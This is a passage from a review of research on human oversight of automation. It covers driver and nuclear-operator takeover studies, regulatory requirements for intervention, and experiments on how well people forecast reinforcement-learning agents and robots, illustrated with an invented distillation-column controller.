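Intervening before an alarm is another sign of anticipation. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers whose cars could steer and control their speed under supervision, and analysed 6,206 that happened while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. This doesn't show that the drivers anticipated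 a failure, because braking or steering can switch the system off.

In a second analysis, Wang and Zhou examined why drivers take over. They fitted a model to how drivers braked after taking over, then used it to simulate how a person would have driven just before the takeover. Takeovers were more likely when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the remaining distance, than the simulated driver would have. The drivers seem to have intervened when the automation departed from what a person would do.

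On the invented column, an operator with the same habit would interrupt normal operation, because the controller departs from human practice whenever it runs at 94% of the flooding rate. Early intervention therefore counts as anticipation only if the plant was heading for a limit. Researchers can check this by running a copy of the simulation without the intervention.

A third measure is how long a silent deviation goes unnoticed. The researcher makes a sensor drift or a valve stick without setting off an alarm, and times how long the operator takes to mention it or act on it. Suppose three operators notice after 6, 11 and 25 minutes, and a fourth never does. It is better to report that half noticed within 15 minutes and three-quarters within 30 than to report the 14-minute average, which leaves out the fourth operator.

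Experts can also watch the session and judge whether the crew is following events. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes a 2009 experiment at Halden in which automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to 50% power, and operators supported it when systems failed. A process expert pressed buttons to mark when the crew fell "out of the loop" and when it came back. The researchers combined these marks with performance data, simulator logs, video and interviews, and searched for unusual episodes. Experts judged that the crew was in the loop in 127 of these episodes and probably out of it in 17. After examining the 17 more closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that high automation had not caused the expected harm. The method is thorough, but it relies on experts agreeing about what a crew had in mind.

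### Scoring the takeover itself

Driving research has the most detailed methods for scoring takeovers. *PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard simulator test for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. Each of its 12 sections starts with about 45 seconds of automated driving at 100 km/h, while the driver picks out the largest circle on a low-mounted screen. The car then asks the driver to take over when an obstacle is 221 metres, or about eight seconds, ahead. Four sections require no lane change, so drivers cannot learn to swerve every time.

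The test produces several kinds of score, and each has an equivalent on the column:

| What is scored | Driving test | Invented column |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Time from the request to the first braking, steering or other action that switches the system off | Time from the hand-back to the first change of reflux or steam |
| Margin kept | Time-to-collision (distance divided by closing speed) when the car leaves its lane | Smallest distance to flooding |
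| Quality of control | Hardest braking, sideways acceleration, weaving | Size of the swings in reflux and steam |
| Outcome | Collisions, and near-collisions with a time-to-collision under one second | Flooding, shutdowns, product outside its specification |

Even response time has no single definition. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found that some researchers measure it until the driver's hands return to the wheel, while others measure it until the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10%. An earlier analysis they cite found mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. They calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from manufacturers' reports on real cars, and they warn that simulator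 results may not transfer directly to the road. Some drivers also take far longer than the average, so a test should report the slowest responses as well as the mean.

Drivers can take over quickly but poorly. When Schömig and colleagues cut the time available for a takeover from 8 to 5.5 seconds, drivers reacted faster but more harshly, and may not have had time to understand the situation. The researchers chose eight seconds for the final test. Liang and colleagues also found in other studies that tight time limits lead to quick takeovers with poor control.

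Wang and Zhou's road data show that a driver's first action doesn't end the danger. They looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time-to-collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Some of this decline was expected because drivers tend to take over when a situation is already getting worse. The data also cannot show what would have happened if the automation had stayed on.

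Suppose the controller hands back control when the column is at 95% of its flooding rate and climbing by 0.25 points a minute, which leaves 20 minutes before it floods. Operator A cuts the steam by a third after 20 seconds. The rising vapour can no longer hold the liquid on the column's trays, so the liquid pours down and both products miss their specifications for three hours. Operator B spends four minutes finding out why the controller handed back control, then lowers steam and reflux in small steps. The column peaks at about 96.5% and the products stay within specification.

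Operator A responded faster and had the larger margin, but Operator B made the better takeover. If the column had been climbing by 2 points a minute, it would have flooded after two and a half minutes, while Operator B was still checking. So a response time is useful only when compared with the time available, which may be minutes in a plant but is seconds in a car.

In the driving test, Schömig and colleagues wanted all drivers to be equally unaware when the takeover request came, so the obstacle and any traffic behind appear only at that moment. This makes it easier to compare warning displays, but it leaves nothing for a driver to anticipate. To find out whether drivers who forecast well also take over better, researchers would have to let the signs of trouble build up gradually.

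### Trials in nuclear control rooms

The evidence from conditions closest to a working plant comes from nuclear simulators with professional crews. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which models a whole plant. They tested automation transparency, the principle that displays should show the automation's responsibilities, goals and current actions.

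In the first two experiments, the displays showed the workings of automation attached to individual parts of the plant, including controllers, interlocks, programs that switch groups of components on or off in sequence, and devices that keep values within limits. Crews performed better with these transparent displays. In the third experiment, software with its own displays took over whole procedures that operators would normally carry out, and the benefit did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson advise designers not to assume that transparency helps when automation takes over whole procedures.

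An earlier Halden evaluation suggests why. In a talk printed in Johnsen's *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (2011), Jamieson described software that worked through a plant's start-up until the reactor reached 50% power. It paused when it met a problem and resumed only after the operator had dealt with the problem and pressed "Continue". The software did not change overall task performance, but operators were worse at detecting problems with it. The displays increased their trust. Operators said the design gave a good overview and supported prediction, but the software's strategy was unclear when it paused.

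This pause resembles a hand-back because the operator has to work out what has gone wrong and what the software was about to do. Operators liked the support for prediction, but the software still left them less clear during the pause and worse at detection. Nobody compared their opinions about prediction with a forecast score.

Displays designed to explain automation have also had mixed results elsewhere. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed mostly military tests of a leading model for such displays. Situation awareness improved slightly in one study and not at all in another.

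Jamieson and Skraaning have also questioned the lumberjack model, a broader theory that the more a system automates, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. In their 2018 talk, they reanalysed a 2002 French simulator experiment with three degrees of automated procedures. Automation made routine work more efficient (p < 0.014) but had no significant effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The printed statistics are consistent with six participants who each tried all three degrees of automation. A test that small could easily miss a real effect, and the participants were mostly engineers working alone.

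*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reported a full-scope study with expert operators. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not properly tested what happens when automation fails. The same objection applies to any test of takeover, because if the automation never fails in a way that makes operators resume its work, the test measures only how well they supervise it.

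All of these experiments used automation that followed procedures or control rules written by engineers, rather than a learned controller. An operator who knew the procedure could work out the next step, and a transparent display only had to show which step the automation had reached. A learned controller has no such list of steps to display, so the benefits found in the first two experiments may be smaller for it.

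### What regulators require

None of the three texts below requires a forecast score, though all of them deal with whether people can understand automation and step in.

The US aviation rule 14 CFR 25.1302, adopted in 2013, covers equipment that pilots of large aircraft use on the flight deck. Equipment behaviour that matters for flying the aircraft must be "predictable and unambiguous" and must allow the crew to intervene in a way that suits the task. In advisory circular AC 25.1302-1, the Federal Aviation Administration explains that trained pilots should know enough about what the system will do, after they act or the situation changes, to operate it safely.

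That nearly describes a forecasting task, but the circular doesn't call for one. Manufacturers can support their case by comparing the equipment with an approved design, describing how it works, analysing it, having pilots evaluate it, or testing it in a simulator or aircraft. Equipment that is new, complex or closely tied to other systems needs more evidence, so a learned controller probably would too. A manufacturer could include forecasting questions in a pilot evaluation.

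Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after an automatic function called MCAS, which the pilots could not anticipate, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Skraaning and colleagues cite emails between the function's developers and the regulator as evidence that the designers deliberately made it invisible to pilots.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies more heavily on simulators. *Novices as models of expert operators* explains that the NRC began to require plants to have simulators for operator examinations and requalification after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. NRC staff review control room designs using NUREG-0711 (third revision, 2012), which is a guide rather than a regulation. One of its steps is integrated system validation, in which crews work through realistic scenarios, including equipment failures and accidents, on a simulator that closely matches the finished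 control room. The crews should be people like those who will run the plant, not the engineers who designed it.

The guide calls for measures of plant behavior, task performance, situation awareness and workload. The applicant sets criteria in advance, and whether the design passes depends on some of these measures. Of the three regimes, this one has the most obvious place for a forecast score. A freeze probe with projection questions could measure situation awareness, but the guide doesn't prescribe that method or a minimum score. The NRC also runs its own experiments with novices, operators and former operators, partly to inform the staff who review designs.

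Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, makers of AI systems classed as high-risk must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for unexpected behaviour, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 14 sets no standard for how well they must be able to predict what the system will do, and no method for measuring that ability.

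The maker must test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance and document the arrangements for overseeing it. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including critical infrastructure, the maker assesses its own compliance. Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A forecasting test could help show competence, but the Act does not prescribe any particular evidence.

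These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them in July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The invented column's controller might not fall under Article 14, because the Act's list covers AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, but not in chemical production. In the United States, the workplace safety regulator requires plants that handle large amounts of hazardous chemicals to consider human factors when they analyse hazards. It does not require a simulator trial of the control room or a test of whether operators can anticipate a new controller.

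## How well do people forecast learned agents, and do explanations help?

Most forecasting experiments use students and online volunteers, who usually do better than guessing, but often not by much. Nearly everyone predicts certain decisions wrongly. Explanations improve people's descriptions of an agent more reliably than they improve forecasts.

### The Four Towers experiment

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments, Four Towers, and reported it in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University and excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course.

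Participants watched an agent play a simple war game. The agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, each holding one friendly or enemy object, such as a fort, a city or another tank. At each decision the agent had to attack one of the four objects. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or its friends took damage. A large fort could be worth more points than a small one but also did more damage to the tank, so the agent had to weigh immediate points against surviving to earn more.

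The agent learned by playing 30,000 games. Six neural networks each predicted the future points of one type that an attack would bring. The types were damage to enemy forts, destruction of enemy forts, and the same pair for friendly forts and for towns and cities. The agent added the six predictions and chose the attack with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is a possible attack, and Q is the agent's estimate of the points it will earn from then on, with later points counting for less.

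One kind of explanation, reward bars, showed these six predictions separately for each of the four possible attacks, 24 bars in all. On the invented distillation column, suppose the controller predicts that a high-throughput run would earn 60 points for extra product but lose 35 for energy and 15 for running close to flooding. Holding steady would earn 20 and lose 12 and 2. The totals are 10 and 6, so the controller starts the run, and the bars show the operator that the extra product outweighs the flooding penalty.

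The other kind, saliency maps, showed which objects mattered most to a prediction. The software changed one property of one object at a time, for instance turning a small fort into a large one or shifting its health by 30%, and recalculated the predicted points. The more the prediction changed, the brighter the object appeared. An engineer could do the same for the column by changing the feed temperature reading slightly and recording how much the controller's predictions changed.

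About 30 people saw no explanation, and similar numbers saw the maps, the bars or both. Each person worked through 14 decisions in a two-hour session. For each one, they clicked on the object they thought the agent would attack, wrote down why, and then saw the agent's choice and their group's explanation of it. Each forecast could therefore draw only on explanations of earlier decisions. At the end, participants described how the agent worked and filled in a standard workload questionnaire.

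### Better descriptions, uneven forecasts

Anderson and colleagues turned each description into a mental-model score. To get the full 100 points, a description had to include four principles: the agent acts consistently, it tries to maximise its score, it attacks enemies and not friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. Subtler observations added a little to the score, and misconceptions reduced it a little.

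People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw none (p = 0.005). The printed statistics imply a large gap of about 23 points, but scores within each group varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 31. Reward bars seemed to help more than saliency maps. People who saw bars scored significantly higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012), while the advantage of seeing maps was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

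The forecasts did not follow the same pattern:

| Decisions | How people did |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of the group without explanations were right |
| 6, 9 and 11 | The group with both explanations did worst, and the group with none did best |
| 4 and 7 | No group beat 25%, but the two groups with reward bars did best |
| 10 and 12 | No group beat 25%, the chance level |

The fifth decision was easy to predict because there was only one enemy on the map. At the tenth and twelfth, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and few people had reason to expect that.

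Reward bars helped at the fourth and seventh decisions, where an enemy tank was threatening a friend. Many people expected the agent to deal with the tank, but it ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy, probably because none of its six types of points concerned tanks. At the fourth decision, 19 people forecast correctly, 13 of whom had seen the bars. (The paper also gives the share of wrong forecasts as 77%, which would mean about 28 were correct.) By the count of 19, about 21% of people with bars were right, compared with 10% of those without, so most people were wrong even with the bars.

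The three decisions at which the group with both explanations did worst are weak evidence that explanations hurt forecasts. With about 30 people in a group, chance alone can easily shift the score at a single decision by nine percentage points. If all four groups were equally good and their order at each decision were random, this pattern would appear at three or more of the 14 decisions roughly one time in ten. Koujalgi and colleagues also found no significant difference between the groups when they rescored the data with partial credit. The safest reading is that explanations did not improve forecasts overall and may have made some worse.

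Workload is one possible reason. People who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007). People with both explanations also felt more time pressure than the separate increases from bars and maps would add up to. One of them called it "confusing all around". At the sixth decision, where this group did worst, a participant with no explanations forecast correctly by reasoning that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. The comparison with the maps-only group isn't entirely fair, because people with both explanations had four rows of saliency maps to look at instead of one.

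### What the two measures capture

A person's description score and forecast score can differ because they test different knowledge. Two of the four principles, that the agent is consistent and that it maximises its score, don't indicate which enemy it will attack next. Similarly, an operator who knows that the column's controller saves energy and avoids flooding would get a good description score but might still have no idea what it will do at 14:05.

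The two scores also had different answer keys: one was the four principles the designers wanted the agent to follow, and the other was what the agent did. At the sixth decision, someone who trusted the principle about healthy targets could easily have chosen wrongly. A plant that based its answer key on the controller's design documents would have the same problem, because a policy can depart from what its designers intended.

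People can also learn something true about an agent that is of little use for forecasting. Anderson and colleagues found a flaw in their agent's predictions, which came from the way it learned. After each action it updated the prediction for each type of points, c, by this rule:

new Q_c(s, a) = 0.9 × old Q_c(s, a) + 0.1 × [points of type c just earned + 0.9 × Q_c(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next situation and a′ is the agent's next action. During training, some of those next actions were random attacks, including attacks on friends, so the agent learned to predict heavy losses from harming friends. The random attacks stopped after training, but the agent still predicted those losses, even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen reward bars. They were right about the agent, but this probably did little to help them predict its next target,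 because it never seemed to attack a friend when it had another option.

Participants' written reasons suggest that the bars had another drawback. Many people who saw bars forecast the agent's action by imagining the next set of bars, and the group with only bars referred to the current state of the game significantly less often than the other groups. Operators who concentrate on a display of the controller's reasoning might likewise pay less attention to the column. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on request, because people did well on the easy decisions without them.

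### Copying actions or inferring goals

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, studied two ways a person who has seen an agent act in a few situations might predict what it will do in new ones. In imitation, the person finds the most similar example and expects the same action. In inverse reinforcement learning, the person works out from the agent's actions what reward it seems to be pursuing, then expects the action that would earn that reward in the new situation.

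On the column, an operator who imitates might remember another day with cold feed and high demand and expect the same steam setting. An operator who infers the goal might reason that the controller will use more steam to increase throughput until the column is close to flooding. The goal-based forecast could still work on a day unlike any the operator has seen.

Imitation and inferring the goal need different examples. For imitation, Lage and colleagues had software choose separate situations so that copying the most similar ones would give as few wrong forecasts as possible in other situations. For inferring the goal, the software chose short runs of consecutive actions that ruled out as many other possible rewards as it could.

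A small made-up case shows how a choice rules out rewards. An agent can reach its goal by crossing three white tiles, or by crossing one white tile and one red one. Call the reward for each colour w and r, and ignore the discount on later rewards. If the agent takes the long way round, then

3w ≥ w + r, so r ≤ 2w.

If stepping onto a white tile loses the agent 10 points (w = −10), stepping onto a red tile must lose it at least 20. A reader would learn much less from a single example of the agent stepping onto a white tile, because it doesn't show the alternative the agent rejected.

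Lage and colleagues first tried this with software in place of people. One program predicted the agent's actions by imitation and another by inferring the reward, and each did far better with examples chosen for its own method. They then recruited 147 people online and showed each person one kind of example in one of two settings.

In a simulator of HIV treatment, the agent chose whether to give each of two drugs, which made four possible actions. Participants saw 12 examples showing six blood measurements as bars, with the names of the disease, drugs and measurements disguised. In a gridworld, a board of 81 coloured tiles, the agent moved around collecting or losing points according to the colours, and participants saw 24 examples. After three practice forecasts, everyone made nine that counted, with the examples still on the screen. Scores for those nine questions were:

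| | Guessing | Software, examples suited to its method | Software, examples suited to the other method | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV simulator | 25% | 67–78% | 33% | 33–45% |
| Gridworld | 20% | 78–100% | 11–22% | 37–38% |

In the HIV simulator, 78% of participants described some form of imitation, and only one described inferring a goal. Participants who saw examples chosen for imitation got 45% of the questions right, compared with 33% for the others, a statistically significant difference. The difference matters for training, but neither score is high. Out of nine questions, the two groups got about four and three right, and guessing would get just over two.

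In the gridworld, the choice of examples made no difference, but how people used them seemed to matter much more. Those who described inferring a goal got 66% right, while those who described imitation got 27%, not far above guessing. However, the researchers sorted people by their written answers instead of assigning them a method, and more than half of the answers were too vague to sort. People who understood the game may have been better both at forecasting and at explaining how they did it.

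A few participants also thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it responded only to the colour of the tiles.

Lage and colleagues suspect that people tend to forecast by imitation when they don't know the field. Experienced operators know their plant, so they may be more inclined to infer the controller's goal, but a learned controller may run the plant in a way they have never seen. A trainer could ask operators how they made their forecasts, then use the answers to choose between showing them varied snapshots and longer runs.

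### Explanations that name the danger

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim and colleagues got better forecasts with a much simpler message. The agent in their up-or-down forecasting task, described earlier, also had to avoid one kind of coloured shape on its way to the green square.

The explanations came from extra networks trained alongside the agent, one for each source of reward. Each network learned how strongly its source affected each position. To explain a choice, the software compared the agent's route with the other one and stated the main difference in a sentence, for example that the lower route passed dangerous blue obstacles and going up felt safer. Other participants saw a heatmap of the agent's predicted rewards, the average predicted reward for each route, or only the agent's choice.

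Each person made three forecasts. The researchers rigged the first by deciding which shape was dangerous only after the person had answered, so that everyone got it wrong. They then kept the dangerous shape the same and scored the other two forecasts:

| What people saw | Both forecasts right |
|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 86% (18 of 21) |
| Average predicted reward for each route | 67% (14 of 21) |
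| Heatmap | 63% (12 of 19) |
| Agent's choice only | 55% (11 of 20) |

Guessing would get both right 25% of the time. The experiential explanation did better than no explanation, but the difference was barely statistically significant. Its lead over the other two explanations was not significant.

The result shows that people can use a sentence that names the danger, but not that they understood the agent more generally, because the sentence gave them nearly everything they needed for the next two forecasts. People who saw only the agent's choice had to work out from one example which shape the agent was avoiding. Telling an operator that the controller is backing away from flooding might help in the same way, if flooding is also the main concern next time. Alabdulkarim and colleagues also tried their method in a richer game with 15 such networks, but they checked only whether the networks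 matched the agent, not whether people forecast it better.

Other experiments support explanations that connect actions to causes. Anderson and colleagues note that in Madumal and colleagues' StarCraft experiment, people who saw causal explanations forecast significantly better than the comparison groups.

### Recent experiments

Several newer studies measure something close to forecasting. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested whether people could tell why an agent had failed. The agent had learned to make coffee in a fixed virtual kitchen, and the researchers made it fail by removing, moving or blocking objects. All 70 participants saw a video and four snapshots of the attempt, and some also saw generated pictures of how the kitchen would have had to look for the agent to act correctly.

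Participants named the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time. People who saw the pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for people who did not. They also reported a lower workload and took about as long as the others. The researchers did not ask anyone to forecast what the agent would do next.

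Diagnosis still matters when an operator takes over. After the column's controller hands back control, a similar display might show the feed temperature at which the controller would have kept running. That could help the operator find the cause faster, but it would come too late to help them anticipate the hand-back.

An explanation that helps people forecast an agent's next action may not help them identify its goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), 100 people saw various explanations of an agent and tried to identify its goal, such as eating dots or losing a life. They scored lowest, 28.7% and 22.5%, with the two explanations that focused on the agent's next action. With one of these, they consistently mistook the agent's goal for a different one.

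*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) covers teams of agents that each act on their own information. Its explanations separated what was certain to happen from what was only possible. People who saw them predicted which tasks would come next better than people who saw explanations of single agents. Operators of a plant with several learned controllers would face a similar problem, because each controller's next move may depend on what the others do.

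Another approach is to make the agent's rules readable. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people used a decision tree, a branching set of if-then rules, to work out an agent's next action in Ms Pacman. They had the tree in front of them, so this tested whether they could follow the rules rather than anticipate the agent from memory. If a plant's controller were itself such a tree, operators could look up its next move, provided they could trace the branches within five minutes.

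Researchers sometimes collect forecasts without using them as a measure. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) asked 30 people to forecast a StarCraft agent's next action, but only to get them thinking before they wrote their own explanations.

### From game players to operators

None of the experiments above tested whether professional operators could forecast the moves of a learned controller for a plant, a power grid or air traffic. The nuclear simulator trials described earlier came closest, but they involved neither a learned controller nor scored forecasts. Conclusions about operators therefore have to rest on studies of people who differ from them in several ways.

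The most obvious difference is that operators spend years learning how their process behaves, while participants in Four Towers had a 20-minute tutorial. Some participants did have relevant experience, as 77% had played real-time strategy games for more than ten hours and 51% were studying engineering. In the groups that saw no explanation or only maps, people with these backgrounds wrote better descriptions of the agent. However, these backgrounds made little difference to their forecasts. Gaming is a poor substitute for a career in a control room, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who know the field can forecast the agent.

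Expertise could make some forecasts worse. Participants who expected the agent to protect its friend from the tank were forecasting what a sensible player would do. Operators have much stronger habits about how to run a column, and these are most likely to mislead them when the controller departs from those habits, such as when it heads for 94% of the flooding rate. This is an inference from the game, and none of these studies tested it on operators.

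Game players also had an easier job in some respects. They had up to eight minutes for most decisions in Four Towers and nothing else to do, whereas the column's controller acts every five minutes. The agent had only four possible attacks, yet the fullest display had 24 bars with five saliency maps behind each, or 120 maps. Anderson and colleagues say they don't know whether their explanations would work with many more actions. Operators, however, could have months to get used to a display, which might reduce the overload that participants felt in a two-hour session.

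The accuracy figures from these studies are therefore of little use for predicting an operator's score. The finding most likely to carry over to operators is that describing an agent well doesn't guarantee good forecasts, because description and forecasting are different tasks, whoever does them. A plant would have to test for itself whether an explanation helps a particular crew with a particular controller.

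## Does watching a controller for longer make people better at forecasting it?

In the experiments below, people forecast a machine better after watching it, but they improved mainly in the kinds of situation they had watched, and the improvement soon levelled off.

### Watching a robot reach for a bottle

Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), measured how much people learn from watching a robot. They recruited 25 people online and showed them videos of HERB, a two-armed robot, reaching for a bottle on a table. The bottle could stand at any of 15 points on a grid, and the videos covered 13, starting with the simplest reaches. Planning software chose motions that kept the arm's path short and clear of obstacles. The researchers told people to try to learn how the robot moved, so the viewing was closer to training than to casual exposure.

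Everyone took the same test before and after the training videos. In each of six situations, they saw a still picture of the robot and the bottle and spent a minute imagining how the arm would move. They then watched three videos of different motions and picked the one that matched what they had expected, or "none". Nobody was told the right answers. Two situations also appeared in the training videos, two changed the arm's starting position or added an obstacle, and two used the bottle positions that the training videos had left out.

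Accuracy rose from 62% to 77% (guessing among the three videos would give 33%). It was highest, at 84%, for the situations people had watched, and did not improve for the two bottle positions missing from the videos. Participants still tended to agree that the videos helped them predict the robot in new situations (5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7).

With only two questions of each kind per person, the comparison between kinds is imprecise, and the differences were not statistically significant. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that taking the test beforehand could have inflated the gain by showing people what to look for.

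### Motion that looks odd

Dragan and Srinivasa then repeated the experiment with 24 new people, after changing the planning software to avoid moving the wrist and move the shoulder more, the opposite of how people reach. Accuracy started at 34%, about the level of guessing, and rose to 48%.

Familiarization helped people about as much with the odd motion (a gain of 14 percentage points) as with the natural one (15), although the paper says its usefulness depends on how natural the motion is. Scores for the two motions differed before training, and so also after it. On questions where one of the wrong videos showed the natural motion, 43% of answers after training picked the real motion, up from 29% before, but 48% picked the natural one. People had learned something about the robot, but they were still more likely to expect it to move as they would.

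In a follow-up, separate groups of 25 people watched 13, 21 or 29 videos of the odd motion. The groups that saw more videos were no better at predicting the motion afterwards, and the group that saw 29 did worse, though the drop was of borderline statistical significance. If people had only needed more evidence to give up their first expectation, 29 videos should have helped. Perhaps they couldn't work out the rule behind the motion by watching, since it was a trade-off among the arm's seven joints.

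Operators' own habits may be just as hard to unlearn. When the invented column's controller does roughly what they would do, watching it should improve forecasts that are already good. But if it keeps raising steam past the point where they would have stopped, they may still expect it to stop, even after months of seeing it continue.

Operators have advantages over Dragan and Srinivasa's participants, who spent less than an hour on the whole study. Operators watch for months and find out within five minutes whether a forecast was right. But a reaching arm is easy to see, while an operator has to infer the controller's behaviour from trends of reflux, steam and pressure.

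Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that the robot still has to produce motion that isn't too unnatural. This advice is hard for a plant to follow, because a controller made to imitate the staff could lose the savings it gets from unfamiliar settings.

Watching also made people willing to stand closer to the robot. In a third experiment, 16 people stood as near to HERB as they could while feeling sure that its arm would not hit them. After watching the videos, they stood about 19 centimetres closer. Their average position was close to the true safe distance, but half of them stood too near. Of these eight, five had watched the natural motion and three the odd one. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it discourages too much trust. The sample is too small to establish that, but people who get somewhat better at forecasting a machine may well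 overestimate their improvement.

### Contrast instead of repetition

If people can't find the rule by watching more examples, different examples may help. Variation theory, which education researchers developed in classrooms, holds that people learn a concept by seeing some features change while others stay fixed. It recommends repeating an example, then contrasting it with things that are not examples, then varying the superficial details. Dragan and Srinivasa's videos provided repetition and variety but no contrast, because they never showed a motion the robot would not make.

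In *Varying How We Teach*, Horter, Glassman and colleagues tested the value of contrast in a preliminary study. Their robot arm turned its joints one at a time, starting at the wrist, which looks odd. One group of about 20 people watched it reach for 14 targets. A second group of similar size saw only seven targets, but watched two videos side by side for each. The researchers marked the correct video, which showed the wrist-first motion, while the other showed an arm that started at the shoulder. A third group had no training.

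Everyone then picked the robot's motion from three videos in six situations:

| Training | All six situations | Situations seen in training | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | | |
| 14 correct examples | 52.4% | 57.1% | 50.0% |
| 7 correct examples, each beside a wrong one | 70.2% | 65.8% | 72.4% |

Untrained people did far worse than guessing because they picked the natural motion about 90% of the time. The overall advantage of contrast was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but the advantage in new situations was (p = 0.01).

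Two features of the study weaken that second result. The analysis seems to have counted each person twice, which would make a difference look more certain than it is. The test also used three videos showing the wrist-first, shoulder-first and natural motions, so the contrast group had already learned to reject one of the two wrong answers. They may have understood the robot better, or only recognised a motion they knew to be wrong.

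A trainer at a plant could easily provide contrast by replaying an afternoon from the column's records on a simulator and showing the controller's path beside the path an experienced operator would have chosen, both labelled. Operators would then see what the controller did next to what they were most likely to have wrongly expected. Nobody seems to have tried this with plant operators and a learned controller.

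### Choosing the examples that teach most

A trainer who can show only a few examples has to choose them well. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built on the idea, described earlier, that an example is informative if it rules out many of the rewards an agent might be pursuing. They also preferred examples with little visual clutter, and tried to make each scene look like the one before so that people would notice the change that caused the new behaviour. Choosing examples this way improved people's forecasts on difficult questions. Ordering the examples from least to most informative had no strong effect.

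Their next paper took account of what the viewer already expects. Suppose a delivery robot takes two extra steps to get round some mud. A viewer can infer that the robot treats crossing mud as at least as bad as taking two extra steps, but not how much worse. In the next scene, avoiding the mud would take four extra steps. The viewer may expect another detour, but the robot drives straight through. Crossing mud must therefore be as bad as taking between two and four extra steps, and in this example it is as bad as taking three. The viewer learns a lot from the second scene because it contradicts what the first one led them to expect.

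Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote software that chose examples in this way:

1. It drew a sample of the beliefs that a viewer might hold about the robot's reward.
2. For each belief, it worked out what the viewer would expect the robot to do.
3. It showed the example that would rule out the most remaining beliefs.
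4. It updated its estimate of the viewer's beliefs and started again.

The researchers compared this with their earlier method, which judged an example against paths that differed from the robot's by a single step, though people rarely imagine such paths. They recruited 216 people online and analysed the results of 212. Participants learned three small games from five to seven examples each, then predicted the robot's whole route in six new situations per game.

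The new method made no significant difference overall (p = 0.49). People who had seen its examples got 83% of easy questions right, compared with 90% for the earlier method, and 44% of hard questions right, compared with 37%. They also reported more mental effort and took longer to answer. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few examples may have been too surprising to take in.

The study also showed how to estimate a question's difficulty in advance, using the share of the viewer's possible beliefs that lead to the right forecast. Suppose a viewer thinks crossing mud is as bad for the robot as taking somewhere between two and ten extra steps, with every value in that range equally likely. If a detour adds only one step, every value correctly predicts that the robot will take it. If the detour adds four steps, only values between two and four, a quarter of the range, correctly predict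 that the robot will drive through the mud. Participants got 86% of the easy questions right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. They were also less confident about the harder questions.

The method assumes that the robot always takes the best action for a known reward, which a learned controller may not do, and that the viewer knows which features matter. A plant could use a simpler version that needs no model of the reward, in which a trainer asks operators to forecast a range of simulated situations and then teaches from the ones that most operators got wrong.

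### What observers read into a learning agent

Lee and colleagues told people which features mattered to the robot. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) gave people less guidance and studied what they inferred from watching an agent that was still learning. Nine people first watched an agent learn to cross a frozen lake and described what they thought was going on. Then 34 others watched clips from the beginning, middle and end of two robots' training. One robot learned to clean a room without breaking furniture, and the other learned to push a box of medication across a table.

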